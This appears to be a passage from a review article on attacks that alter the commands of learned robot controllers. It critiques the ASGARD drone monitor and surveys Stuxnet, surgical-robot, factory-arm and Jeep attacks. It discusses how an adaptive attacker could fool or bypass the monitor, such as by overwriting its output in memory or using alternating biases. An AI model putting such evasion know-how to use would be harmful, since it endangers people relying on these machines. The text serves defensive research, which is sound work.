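A drone in flight has no direct information about whether it is under attack, so in the second phase a "student" encoder learns to produce the same 15 numbers from the last 80 time steps of flight. This is possible because an altered command changes how the drone moves. Residual detectors in control theory rely on the same effect. A student version of the monitor learns to make the same corrections as the original. On board, the student monitor processes every command, so it doesn't need a separate alarm to activate it.

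Salehi and Pattabiraman compared ASGARD with an ordinary reinforcement learning controller and with ARMOR, an earlier drone controller that Pattabiraman helped develop. ARMOR also learns in two phases, but it was designed to withstand false sensor readings and sends its commands straight to the actuators. They trained ARMOR on action attacks for this comparison. Because ASGARD uses a modified version of ARMOR's encoder and policy, the comparison also gives a rough idea of how much the monitor contributes.

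| Command attacked | Range of bias | Longest attack | Missions completed, ordinary controller | Missions completed, ARMOR | Missions completed, ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | −4 to 4 | 90 s | 18% | 25% | 95% |
| Roll | −1 to 1 | 90 s | 19% | 23% | 94% |
| Thrust | −5 to 5 | 120 s | 61% | 68% | 97% |
| Gain | −15 to 15 | 150 s | 64% | 85% | 94% |
| All four | −1 to 1 | 60 s | 0% | 0% | 67% |

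ASGARD completed an average of 95% of missions across the four attacks on a single command, compared with about 50% for ARMOR and about 40% for the ordinary controller. ASGARD had no crashes in these tests. When all four commands were under attack, it crashed in 10% of missions, while the other two controllers crashed in every mission.

They also report each drone's average distance from its target, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the completion and crash rates. Under the pitch attack, 13% of the ordinary controller's missions ended without a crash or success, so the drone never came within 5 metres of its target. Those missions alone should make the average at least 0.65 metres, but the reported average is 0.31. The completion and crash rates are therefore a better guide.

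### How far the ASGARD result extends

Developers can't anticipate every attack, so Salehi and Pattabiraman also trained ASGARD on one kind of attack and tested it on the others. What it learned carried over unevenly to other commands. After training on pitch attacks alone, it completed 80% of missions under roll attacks and 91% under gain attacks, but only 60% under thrust attacks, no better than the 61% the ordinary controller completed with no defence. After training on gain attacks alone, ASGARD completed 96% of missions under thrust attacks, 81% under roll attacks and 44% under pitch attacks.

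Another test used "stealthy" roll attacks, in which the bias grew steadily or in small steps. ASGARD completed every mission and ARMOR none. This shows that the monitor can follow a slowly growing bias. But the attacker followed a fixed schedule and used no information about the monitor. The attacks in the main tests were also biases within set ranges, and no attacker searched those ranges for the perturbation that the monitor handles worst.

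The comparison also leaves out the most relevant competitors, the training methods of Tessler and Tan and their colleagues. Salehi and Pattabiraman cite both methods but don't test either on the drone. They chose ARMOR because it had outperformed other adversarial training methods, but those methods defended against false sensor readings and other physical disturbances. A policy trained to withstand altered commands might do better than ARMOR here, or it might fail because some of these biases are so large. It could also be combined with a monitor.

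More fundamentally, the defense depends on which memory the attacker can reach. Salehi and Pattabiraman place the monitor, the encoder and the policy in read-only memory. But the monitor's corrected commands, like the policy's commands, change at every step, so they must stay in writable memory until the actuators read them. An attacker who overwrites them there bypasses the monitor. The 15 numbers and the predicted state also change at each step, and an attacker who could alter them might mislead the monitor.

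ASGARD protects the commands only on their way from the policy to the monitor. Salehi and Pattabiraman say that the monitor's position gives an attacker less time to interfere, which is plausible if the actuators read the monitor's output almost immediately. The benefit would be clearer if the monitor ran next to the motors, on separate hardware that the attacker couldn't write to.

If such a protected place exists, a simpler defence than ASGARD would be to run a second copy of the policy there. The monitor receives the same 15 numbers as the policy, so the copy could use them to recompute the original command exactly and ignore the altered one. Salehi and Pattabiraman don't report a comparison with this defence. A learned monitor would have an advantage only if running the policy twice were too slow or took too much computing power, or if the monitor corrected more than the altered command.

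All the flights took place in a simulator with a single model of quadcopter. The monitor learned how that simulated drone moves, so on a real drone it might mistake wind or a worn propeller for an attack. Because it adjusts every command, such a mistake would affect a drone even when it isn't under attack. ASGARD earned normal reward in training without attacks, which suggests that the monitor does little harm in the conditions it was built for. Salehi and Pattabiraman leave other types of robot and the transfer to real machines for future work.

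### What an adaptive attacker would have to know

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. Many defences for image classifiers looked strong until Tramèr and colleagues attacked them in this way, so a defence tested only against fixed attacks may be weaker than it appears.

With ASGARD, the command that reaches the actuators is

M(l, a + δ, ŝ)

where M is the monitor, l stands for the encoder's 15 numbers, and ŝ is the predicted next state. The attacker no longer looks for a harmful value of a + δ, but for a δ that makes the monitor's output harmful. A large δ may be useless if the monitor removes it, while a small one could do damage if the monitor misreads it.

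A much simpler monitor than ASGARD's shows how this could happen. Suppose the monitor estimates the average bias over the last 80 steps and subtracts it from each command. After enough steps, it removes a constant push of 0.1. But pushes that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 average to zero, so the monitor leaves them unchanged, and these pushes do the most damage on the overcorrecting cart.

The attacker can also exploit this monitor's corrections by pushing the action by 0.1 for 80 steps and then switching to −0.1. The monitor is still subtracting 0.1, so the total change is −0.2, twice the attacker's budget. ASGARD's monitor is a trained network with more information and may handle both tricks, but only a test with an attacker who looks for such weaknesses could show that.

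To plan such an attack on ASGARD, the attacker would need to know how the monitor responds to different commands. This requires either a working copy of the monitor or its weights. Read-only memory doesn't hide the weights. The attacker would also need the recent flight history, because the monitor can correct the same altered command differently depending on the last 80 steps. To predict what the corrected command will do, the attacker would need a simulator or a good model of the drone.

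The attacker could also learn by trial and error without the weights, because McMahan and colleagues' argument about a fixed policy applies to a fixed monitor too. The attacker would need a copy of the whole control system that runs in a simulator, and probably more trials than for an unprotected drone. An attacker who can write to memory after the monitor has run needs to know only where the monitor stores its output.

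The table compares these requirements with the attacks researchers have tried on each defence. All the attackers also need write access to the commands.

| Defence | What an adaptive attacker needs | Attack that the researchers tried |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' hardened lander | The hardened policy's weights, the state and the command | MAS, recomputed on the hardened policy |
| Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues' hardened robots | Many runs of the hardened agent | New attackers trained against the hardened agents |
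| Nie and colleagues' hardened agents | Many runs of the hardened agent, then the state and the command | A new Q_adv trained against each policy |
| ASGARD, with commands altered before the monitor | A working copy of the control system, a simulator and the recent flight history | Biases within set ranges, including some that grew on a fixed schedule |
| ASGARD, with commands altered after the monitor | The place in memory where the monitor stores its output | None, because the threat model excludes it |

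## Case reports: altered commands in real machines

At least one attacker has altered the commands sent to real machines. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. *Worm disabled Iran's nuclear centrifuges via their frequency controllers* (Physics Today, 2010) summarises an analysis by the security company Symantec, which found that the worm targeted the devices that set the centrifuges' speed and made the centrifuges speed up and slow down erratically. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has acknowledged it.

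It is less certain how much damage Stuxnet did. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. That was about 12% of the plant's centrifuges, which peaked at 8,692 installed in November 2009, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Centrifuges of this type often broke, and Albright and colleagues say only that Stuxnet could have caused the unusual number of failures.

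Three other well-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers:

- Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, altered the motor commands of RAVEN II, a research robot that a surgeon operates from a console.
- Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), took over the controller of a factory robot arm made by ABB.
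- Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, controlled parts of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network.

A demonstration shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone has carried it out with harmful intent. Quarta and colleagues do mention a real intrusion, a 2014 attack on a German steel mill that left the operators unable to shut down a blast furnace. They also cite 295 security incidents reported to a US government response team in 2015, of which 22 reached the core of critical control systems. Reaching a control system doesn't necessarily mean altering its commands, so these figures are weak evidence of how common action attacks are.

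### Where the commands changed

The attack on the RAVEN II surgical robot is the closest match to the one Lee and colleagues define. The robot's software turns the surgeon's hand movements into motor commands, checks them against fixed safety limits and sends them to the motor electronics. Alemzadeh and colleagues altered the commands between this check and the motor electronics. The electronics didn't check them again, so the motors carried out commands that the software hadn't approved.

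Where the commands were altered made a large difference. In an earlier study described in the paper, other researchers altered the surgeon's commands on the network, before the safety check. The software detected that the resulting motor commands were too strong and stopped the robot.

Stuxnet and the attack on the factory robot interfered earlier, before the controller sent its commands. Stuxnet changed the code on the industrial controllers that send commands to the plant's equipment, and Quarta and colleagues changed the settings that an ABB controller uses to calculate its commands. For a reinforcement learning agent, this would be like tampering with the policy. A monitor that compares the command the controller sent with the one the motor received would find no difference, because the controller itself produced the harmful command.

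Valasek and Miller sent false commands over the Jeep's internal network, which connects its computers. The genuine commands kept arriving, so the brakes and steering could receive contradictory instructions. The attacker in this case adds a competing command, and which one takes effect depends on the receiving computer, so the usual formula, in which the attacker changes a into a + δ, doesn't apply.

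### How attainable the access was

The Jeep attack is the strongest evidence that an outsider can reach a machine's commands. When university researchers first controlled a car's brakes and engine through its internal network in 2010, critics replied that an attacker would need physical access to the car. The same groups demonstrated a remote attack the following year, but didn't name the car or publish the details. Valasek and Miller then remotely attacked the Jeep, an unmodified car that anyone could buy, and say that their attack worked anywhere in the United States. Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and released a software fix, and the network operator blocked the route used in the attack.

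They had chosen the Jeep because an earlier comparison of many models suggested it would be easier to attack than most, so their success doesn't show how hard the average car was to attack.

Quarta and colleagues also gained full control of the ABB controller, starting with a network connection and no valid password. ABB has fixed most of the flaws they reported. They spent about two weeks searching public indexes of internet-connected devices and found 28 industrial robots. For ethical reasons, they didn't connect to any of them, so they can't say how many an attacker could have taken over. Of the 20 robotics specialists who answered their survey, 30% said that their robots were accessible from the internet, and more than half didn't consider an attack realistic. Such a small group may not represent the industry.

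The evidence is weaker for surgical robots. Alemzadeh and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the hospital's network and the robot's control computer, and demonstrate only what happens next. They consider such a break-in quite probable, and cite real intrusions in which attackers took over a blood gas analyser and an X-ray machine. These cases show that attackers have reached specialised medical equipment inside hospitals, though neither machine was a surgical robot. Once on the control computer, the malware needs only the rights of an ordinary user.

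### What the attackers knew about the machine

The Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge*, a 2013 analysis of Stuxnet, describes two attacks in the worm. The earlier and more complex one was designed to damage the centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them, and the later one changed their speed. The analysis draws on the worm's code and on intelligence about the design of the Natanz plant. An attack through gas pressure requires knowing how the plant's valves and centrifuges are connected, so the attackers almost certainly had detailed knowledge of the plant. This doesn't prove they had a working replica to practise on.

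A copy is much easier to get when the machine is mass-produced. Valasek and Miller bought a Jeep. Quarta and colleagues found second-hand ABB robots for sale online at $13,000 to $35,500, and their own complete installation cost about $75,000. An attacker with less money could use ABB's simulator, which is free to download and shares most of its code with the real controller. Some other manufacturers give their software only to customers.

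A manufacturer's simulator differs from the training environment in Lee and colleagues' threat model. It reproduces the robot and its controller, but not necessarily the factory around them. It also doesn't contain a trained agent's reward function, though an attacker often doesn't need it.

Alemzadeh and colleagues assume an attacker who has no source code or internal design documents, but learns how the robot works from published papers and from recordings of its internal data during several operations. The researchers built a simulator to test thousands of attacks without damaging the robot. It models the three joints that contribute most to the position of the instrument's tip. On average, its predictions were off by 1.0 and 1.4 degrees for the two rotating joints and 1.3 millimetres for the sliding one.

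The model calculates one step in 0.011 milliseconds, while the robot receives a new command every millisecond. An attacker with a model this fast could simulate about 90 steps between commands. Calculation time alone would therefore not rule out a look-ahead attack on such a robot, provided the attacker could read its current state.

The attack by Alemzadeh and colleagues needed much less. It only had to detect when the surgeon was operating the robot, because the brakes hold the arms still at other times.

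| Case | Access to the commands | Model or copy of the machine | Knowledge of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (real attack) | Yes, by changing the controllers' code | Detailed plant knowledge, judging by the attack's design | Enough to change the controllers' code |
| Surgical robot (demonstration) | Yes, assuming a break-in to the control computer | A simulator, used for testing | Published papers and recorded data, without source code |
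| Factory robot (demonstration) | Indirect, through the controller's settings | A real robot of the same type | Extensive, from manuals and from analysing the software |
| Jeep (demonstration) | Yes, alongside the genuine commands | A car of the same model | Partial, from analysing the car's software and messages |

The last column lists the nearest equivalent to the weights of a trained network. The attackers needed to know which data controlled the machine and how to change it. None of these accounts describes an attacker using gradients, or any other mathematical search, to find the most harmful command.

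### The size of the changes and the defences

Alemzadeh and colleagues replaced part of a robot's motor commands with random values. The robot's arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds, which could tear tissue in surgery. The robot then went into an emergency stop, and in a few cases the jump broke its cables.

Small errors had no effect on the arm's position unless the attack lasted for more than 64 milliseconds, or about 64 commands in a row. The robot's controller measures the position of the motors in every cycle and corrects deviations, like the cart with feedback in the first section, so it cancels a brief, small push before the arm moves noticeably. This result comes from a detailed model of a real machine and is evidence that feedback protects against weak attacks, although the controller follows a fixed formula and isn't a trained policy.

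RAVEN II's own defences include the limits on motor commands, an emergency stop button and a separate safety processor that can apply the brakes. Because the attack came after the check on the commands, these defences often responded only once the arm had moved. Alemzadeh and colleagues proposed a detector that uses their model to predict the effect of each command before the motor carries it out. They compared it with the existing defences in 1,361 simulations of altered motor commands:

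| | Existing defences | Model-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases detected | 81.0% | 99.8% |
| False alarms among harmless cases | 4.6% | 11.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 90.7% | 92.0% |

The detector caught nearly every harmful command but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Its advantage therefore depends on how much an unnecessary stop matters during an operation. The paper recommends putting the detector as close to the motors as possible, ideally on separate trusted hardware, to leave the attacker less opportunity to change a command after the check.

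The factory robot deviated much less. Quarta and colleagues changed one setting for one joint, and the arm strayed from its path by less than 2 millimetres, which they point out can be enough to ruin a part. They bypassed the robot's optional login system. The robot also had a separate safety board with relays that stop the arm in dangerous conditions, but such a board isn't designed to catch slightly inaccurate movements. The researchers prepared other settings intended to make the arm damage itself. They didn't run these settings, but showed them to a technician who normally operated the robot, and he confirmed that they would be destructive.

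The changes to the Jeep were large and obvious. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* describes a test drive in which Valasek and Miller cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the car ended up in a ditch. However, they could interfere with braking and steering only at low speed. When the car's brake computer received contradictory commands, it switched off automatic collision braking, and the parking assistant that can turn the steering wheel reacted similarly. An older Toyota they had studied lacked this protection, so false commands could make it brake.

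### Why an attacker might hold back

One objection in the second section was that an attacker who can write any command has little reason to make only small changes. Car researchers faced a similar objection in 2010, when critics said that anyone with physical access to a car could simply cut a cable. A remote attacker cannot cut a cable, but could still send the most extreme command available.

An attacker may hold back to avoid discovery. An early version of Stuxnet closed valves in only some parts of the plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It targeted six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section, which the institute says could have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious. The worm also took over the monitoring system, so the operators saw nothing wrong. The covert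 attacks that control theorists describe also alter commands and hide the effects. Albright told The Jerusalem Post, in *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*, that if Stuxnet caused the later damage, the number of broken machines suggested a subtle attack.

An attacker may also accept visible damage as long as nobody identifies the cause. Alemzadeh and colleagues give this as the reason an attacker would not simply disable a surgical robot. Accidental faults have already made surgical robots move unexpectedly and injure patients, so investigators could mistake an attack for another malfunction. In a factory, an attacker may want to put small defects into products, which only works if inspectors don't notice them.

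Small or gradual changes make detection harder on real equipment. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) added simulated attacks to recordings from a physical robot. Their detector could find a sudden deviation well below 1 millimetre, the largest error they consider clinically acceptable, but it could miss the same deviation spread over a longer period.

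Ordinary wear helps hide such an attack. Without any attack, one joint's reported position differed by 0.8 degrees from an accurate external measurement after six hours under a 500-gram load. The detector missed this drift because it examines only about a quarter of a second at a time. Making the detector more sensitive would cause too many false alarms. It makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false alarm rate would mean about 16 false alarms in each hour of surgery. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a slower check that compares measurements over several hours.

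An attacker who needs to avoid detection has a reason to limit the attack, but the limit may differ greatly from Lee and colleagues' per-step budget. Stuxnet's speed changes were apparently large enough to break centrifuges, and it escaped notice by sparing most of them and falsifying what the operators saw. On the surgical robot, a deviation's rate of growth matters as well as its size. A limit on the change from one step to the next would describe this better than a cap that allows the full perturbation immediately.

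Another reason is that access to the command channel doesn't always give full control. The Jeep's computers ignored some commands at higher speeds and switched off features when commands conflicted. The surgical robot's arm can't change position instantly. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its joints take 9 to 26 milliseconds to complete 90% of a commanded movement, so even an abrupt false command produces a short, continuous motion. These limits fit the more general formulation of McMahan and colleagues, in which the permitted replacements depend on the machine's current state. In the Jeep, for example, more replacements would be permitted at low speed than on a motorway.

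Both replies make limited attacks more plausible, but neither shows that attackers need optimisation. Crude changes were enough in all three demonstrations, though the researchers mostly wanted to prove they could gain control. Valasek and Miller say they put little effort into the physical side of the attack. A determined attacker facing a better-defended machine might have more reason to calculate each change.

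### What carries over to learned policies

None of these machines used a reinforcement learning policy. The surgical robot and the factory arm used standard feedback formulas with a few adjustable settings, and a person drove the Jeep with help from its assistance systems. The evidence about access should still apply to many trained agents, because breaking into a control computer doesn't depend on how it calculates its commands. Alemzadeh and colleagues altered commands after they were calculated and before the surgical robot carried them out, and Salehi and Pattabiraman assume an attacker can do the same by writing to their drone's memory.

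The consequences of altered commands are harder to transfer between feedback formulas and trained networks, because testing one can't settle how the other will behave. A feedback formula responds predictably to a deviation. A trained network may respond badly if the altered commands take the machine into a situation that was rare in training, or it may respond better if its training included similar disturbances.

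Human supervision is another difference. A surgeon at a console who sees an arm move unexpectedly can apply the brakes by lifting a foot from the pedal. Zhang and colleagues warn that an autonomous robot may have nobody watching it. They mention SRT-H, a robotic system that completed a long gallbladder operation on a lifelike model patient without a surgeon controlling it.

Two recent studies come close to measuring how a physical machine behaves when a learned policy has to correct for altered commands. Salehi and Pattabiraman altered commands, but only in simulation. Fan and colleagues used a physical robot but altered its observations.
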